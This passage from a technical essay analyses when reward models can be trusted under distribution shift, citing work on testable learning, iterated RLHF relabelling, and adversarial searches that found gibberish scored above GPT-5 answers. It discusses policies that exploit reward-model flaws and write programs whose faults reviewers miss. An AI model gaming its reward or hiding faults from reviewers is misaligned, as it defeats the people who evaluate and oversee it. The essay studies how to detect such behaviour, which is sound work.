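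To prove this, suppose two possibilities remain, and they disagree about how likely label 1 is on some inputs. Take a classifier that predicts 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under the first possibility than under the second, and 1 wherever it is less likely. The classifier makes more errors under the first possibility than under the second, and the tester can't rule out either one.

Garg and colleagues give an example that uses two common assumptions about what changed. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common, but the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. Under label shift, some labels become more common, but the mix of inputs within each label stays the same. Their example uses normal distributions, but a yes-or-no symptom makes the arithmetic easier.

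Suppose half the patients in the training data have an illness, and 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the others have a fever. A classifier that diagnoses the illness from fever alone is wrong for 20% of patients. In the new data, the share of patients with a fever has risen from 60% to 84%. If this is covariate shift, perhaps because local doctors now send more feverish patients to the clinic, 75% of patients with a fever still have the illness, and the classifier's error is 23%. If it is label shift, perhaps because of an epidemic, 90% of the patients are ill and the error is 12%. The tester sees the same fever data in both cases, so a method that uses it to estimate the error can't be right in both.

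The paper's claim that the two errors in its example differ for every classifier is slightly too strong. The errors are equal if the two classes are equally common in training and the classifier's cutoff is halfway between them. But the argument only requires that the errors differ for some classifiers.

Every method of predicting accuracy without labels therefore depends on a stated or unstated assumption about the shift. This includes the confidence-threshold method that the same paper proposes. On one set of photographs of living things, its estimates were off by about 4 percentage points on average when the test images showed subgroups from the training data, and by about 11 points when they showed new subgroups.

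Reward models can still have this problem even when the standard of judgement, and therefore the relation between a complete text and its value, stays the same. A developer could reweight the old judgements to estimate the new average gap, but reweighting cannot add answers that were too rare to appear in the developer's sample. The tester in the theorem does not have this limitation, because it knows the label of every input, however rare.

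### Learners that may refuse

A method that always returns an estimate gives no warning when its assumption fails. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that are allowed to refuse. The learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. It then either rejects or outputs a predictor, and must meet two conditions with high probability:

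- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its predictor has a low error on the test distribution.
- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could be sound by rejecting everything. The framework assumes nothing about the test inputs, but it requires the training inputs to follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. The developer also chooses a class of functions that might describe the labels.

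One of the paper's methods finds a function in this class that fits the training data, then counts the test inputs on which some other function that fits about as well would give a different answer. The learner accepts if there are few such inputs. In the toy case, with all test inputs at x = 3, a learner whose class contains both A and B would reject, because A and B give different answers there, while a learner whose class contains only straight lines would accept.

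A second method compares the averages of the input coordinates, and of products of a few coordinates, between the training and test inputs. If these averages match, two low-degree polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree on the test inputs, because the square of their difference is a polynomial whose average depends only on the averages the method compares.

In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) give guarantees for individual predictions. Their learner guarantees that a prediction is correct only if all the functions in its class that fit the data agree on it, and they prove that no learner can guarantee more predictions without risking a false guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the target function belongs to the class.

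Some classes of functions look modest but require a very large number of examples. Assuming that the target never decreases was enough to rule out B in the toy case. But Klivans and colleagues prove that with d yes-or-no features, a learner for such functions needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples once d is large. At d = 1,000, that would be about a trillion.

### The term that unlabelled data cannot reveal

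So far, soundness has assumed that some function in the class fits both distributions perfectly. Without that assumption, the guarantee becomes

test error ≤ C·λ + ε

where C is a constant, ε is the accuracy the user asks for, and λ, as in the theorem on Wasserstein distance, is the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single function in the class achieves. In the toy case with only straight lines, λ is zero under target A but not under B.

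No learner can give an error guarantee that doesn't depend on λ. Suppose the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. If the test labels follow the same function as the training labels, λ is 0. If every test label is reversed, λ is 1, because any function that is right about an input in training is wrong about it in the test. The learner doesn't see the test labels, so it receives the same data in both cases. Completeness requires it to accept, and soundness in the first case requires it to output something close to the training function. It therefore gives the same output in the second case, where that output is wrong on almost every input. The example is contrived, as Klivans and colleagues say, but it shows that unlabelled data provide no information about λ.

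Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a sharper bound, whose proof shows exactly where λ enters. The learner looks for a predictor h such that, for every function f in the class, h and f disagree on a share of the test inputs no larger than f's training error plus ε. It can check this without test labels. If f* is the function that achieves λ, then

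test error of h ≤ (disagreement between h and f* on test inputs) + (test error of f*)

≤ (training error of f*) + ε + (test error of f*) = λ + ε

The learner can control every term in this bound except the test error of f*. The usual bound also adds the lowest training error of any function in the class. If the training and test distributions are the same and the best function is wrong 5% of the time, the usual bound allows an error of 15% plus ε, while this one allows 10% plus ε. Some methods reweight the training data to reduce the terms that can be measured, but reweighting can increase λ by any amount.

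### From small networks to reward models

In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extend the framework to numerical scores. If their learner accepts, its root-mean-square error on the test distribution is at most the lowest training error in the class plus λ plus ε. The class can contain neural networks of any fixed depth with Lipschitz activation functions. The training inputs must lie in a bounded region or have light tails, and the labels must not be too extreme.

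The running time is polynomial for networks with bounded inputs and one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose output is a smooth S-shaped function of their input. For deeper networks with arbitrary Lipschitz activations, it grows like 2^(k√k·2^(t−1)/ε), ignoring constants and logarithms, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With k = 4,096 and t = 32, the exponent is more than 10¹⁴ even at ε = 1.

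Reward models also contain attention layers, which these networks lack. The method trains its own predictor, using a form of polynomial regression on numerical labels, so a developer could not use it to certify an existing reward model trained on comparisons.

Even with a much faster algorithm, the developer would have to assume that λ is small, meaning that some network in the class matches human judgement on both ordinary and optimized answers. The learner would also probably reject, since it is only required to accept when the inputs have not shifted, and optimization is meant to shift them. The developer would at least learn from a rejection that more judgements are needed.

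### Judging the optimized outputs

People can supply the missing information by judging the optimized policy's answers. Suppose a developer pauses training, draws 300 answers at random from the current policy, and finds none that the reward model seriously overrates. The developer can then be 95% confident that the reward model seriously overrates fewer than 1% of the policy's answers to prompts of the same kind. Because the sample comes from the current policy, this is ordinary validation of that policy rather than extrapolation, and it needs no assumption about slopes, norms or causes.

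The result stops applying when training resumes. If one answer in 10,000 has a fault that makes the reward model score it 10 points too high, a sample of 300 answers will contain no faulty ones 97% of the time. If the next round of training then tilts the policy toward high scores with β = 1, about 69% of the new answers will have the fault.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of relabelling. In each round they collected preferences between the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and optimized a policy against it. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences, while the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at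 high divergences when each round restarted from the original policy.

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four under every design tested. The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor had trouble recovering. The improvement is consistent with a bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), which includes a term for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's outputs. Collecting preferences on data closer to those outputs can reduce that term.

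Relabelling is expensive, but may be less so than it used to be. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, they matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers. They expect a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but that is also an extrapolation. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, picked the preferred answers, so the reduction might not be the same with human annotators.

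The new labels also have to come from the target. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a way to keep improving a reward model on the current policy's answers, using the reward model's own scores to sort them into positive and negative examples. This may help training, but an answer that the reward model badly overrates would count as a positive example, so the procedure cannot replace human judgement as a check on the gap between proxy and target.

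### Outputs that people cannot judge

Relabelling works only if annotators can tell how good an answer is. An annotator with ten minutes to review a 3,000-line program may not reach the considered judgement that defines the target, in which case their verdict is another proxy.

Suppose the policy learns to write programs whose faults reviewers tend to miss. Reviewers will rate these programs highly, and so will the retrained reward model. The measured gap will be small even though the real gap is large, and further rounds of relabelling will reinforce the error.

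Developers can give judges more time, better tools or expert help. They can also test the judges on planted faults, but as with flaws planted in a reward model, the faults that optimization finds may be harder to spot than the planted ones. Relying on that test would again mean trusting a proxy, in this case the judges, beyond the data it was validated on.

Some outputs can't be judged in time, such as a plan whose effects will take ten years to appear. Similarly, Balcan and colleagues point out that if altering an input takes it outside the natural data, its true label may be unavailable, so nobody can compute the error there. The problem is much smaller where a program can check the result. A proof checker can verify a formal proof that no person could follow, although someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant to prove.

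### Random tests and deliberate searches

Passing a test is evidence for an assumption only if the test would probably have failed if the assumption were false. Checking a random sample of answers is therefore a poor test for rare faults, because the sample will probably miss them. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in a billion, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99.999% chance of including no such answers, so finding none hardly changes the odds that they exist.

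*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of a random test and a search can differ. A reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 gave answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 an average score of 17.5 and random token sequences an average of −3.4. None of the random sequences outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, so a tester might have concluded that the model recognizes gibberish. The researchers then trained language models to search for gibberish that scored well. In one version of the search, the gibberish averaged 33.6 and outscored the GPT-5 answer 97.6% of the time. In another, it averaged 43.8 and outscored the GPT-5 answer every time.

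Ordinary training would probably not produce these texts, because the search had no KL penalty and was designed to move away from natural language. Anyone reading them would also notice something wrong. As Zhang and colleagues note, earlier work found reward models favoring answers that look correct to people but aren't, which are harder to catch.

A deliberate search is therefore a much better test than a random sample. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to find unusual answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low. The search needs no human labels, but it will miss answers that both models overrate. If a strong search finds nothing, the developer has some reason to expect that a similar or weaker optimizer will find nothing either. That result is weaker evidence about a later policy that searches better or writes in ways the first policy could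 not.

### The warrants compared

The table applies these distinctions to each warrant. "Confirm" means establishing the assumption on unvalidated inputs, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Warrant | Constrains | What could refute it | What could confirm it | Status for neural reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound on the proxy | Proxy | Two close answers with very different scores | A proof from the weights | Bounds for transformers are far too large or cost much accuracy |
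| Lipschitz bound on the target | Target | Two close answers that people value very differently | Nothing obtainable | No suitable distance between texts and no known constant |
| Bound on the RKHS norm | Target or gap | Judgements that no function within the bound could fit | Nothing obtainable | Nobody can derive a number for human judgement |
| Causal invariance | Target and proxy | Equal score differences with unequal win rates in different groups | Experiments that edit answers, for the edits tried | Training can reduce reliance on some known features |
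| Known mechanism | Proxy, and the target through the features it values | A wrongly predicted score, or a rewarded feature that people dislike | A proof for the proxy, nothing for the target | Partial accounts that can expose flaws |
| Light-tailed errors, independent of true value | Gap | Errors that vary with true value | Nothing obtainable | Sampled scores often look light-tailed, but independence is doubtful |
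| Overoptimization curve | Gap, averaged over outputs | Later judgements that fall off the curve | Later judgements, up to the last one | Fits experiments with gold reward models |
| Agreement between models | Gap, as average accuracy | Labels from the new distribution | The same labels, for that distribution only | Tested mainly on images, and unreliable on inputs selected for errors |

Samples cannot determine the target's missing constants without a further assumption, such as self-similarity. The proxy's Lipschitz constant is the easiest to confirm in principle, but it does not bound the gap between proxy and target on its own.

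No sample can confirm or refute the assumption that errors have light tails, because the definition concerns errors beyond any given size. The assumption is also always true for texts of a given length, since there are only finitely many of them and their errors therefore have a maximum. A useful version has to include numbers, for example that errors above z have a probability of at most e^(−z), which enough judgements could refute. Independence is easier to test because a developer can compare the errors on good and bad answers, but this comparison would miss a dependence that appears only among very rare answers.

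Causal invariance combines a claim about which features of an answer people value with a claim that the reward model responds only to those features. A developer can test the second claim by changing another feature, such as formatting, and rescoring the answer, but someone has to judge whether the change left the valued features intact. If win rates differ between groups, either claim could be false, or annotators in one group may have applied a different standard.

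A developer doesn't strictly need the proof listed for a known mechanism, because comparing the predicted and actual scores on each output would be enough. Assumptions about what people value have no comparable simpler test.

With an overoptimization curve, the developer can keep each extrapolation short by collecting judgements often. How often depends on how rare the undiscovered faults are. Suppose the developer judges 300 answers each time β is halved, and the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million fault by 10 points, as in the earlier example. The sample will probably miss the fault at β = 2 but will almost certainly catch it at β = 1, one halving before it would dominate the outputs. But if the fault starts out in one in a trillion answers and is overrated by more, a single halving of β can raise its share from one in 10,000 to nearly all the answers, so the developer would probably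 miss it in one sample and find it in every answer of the next.
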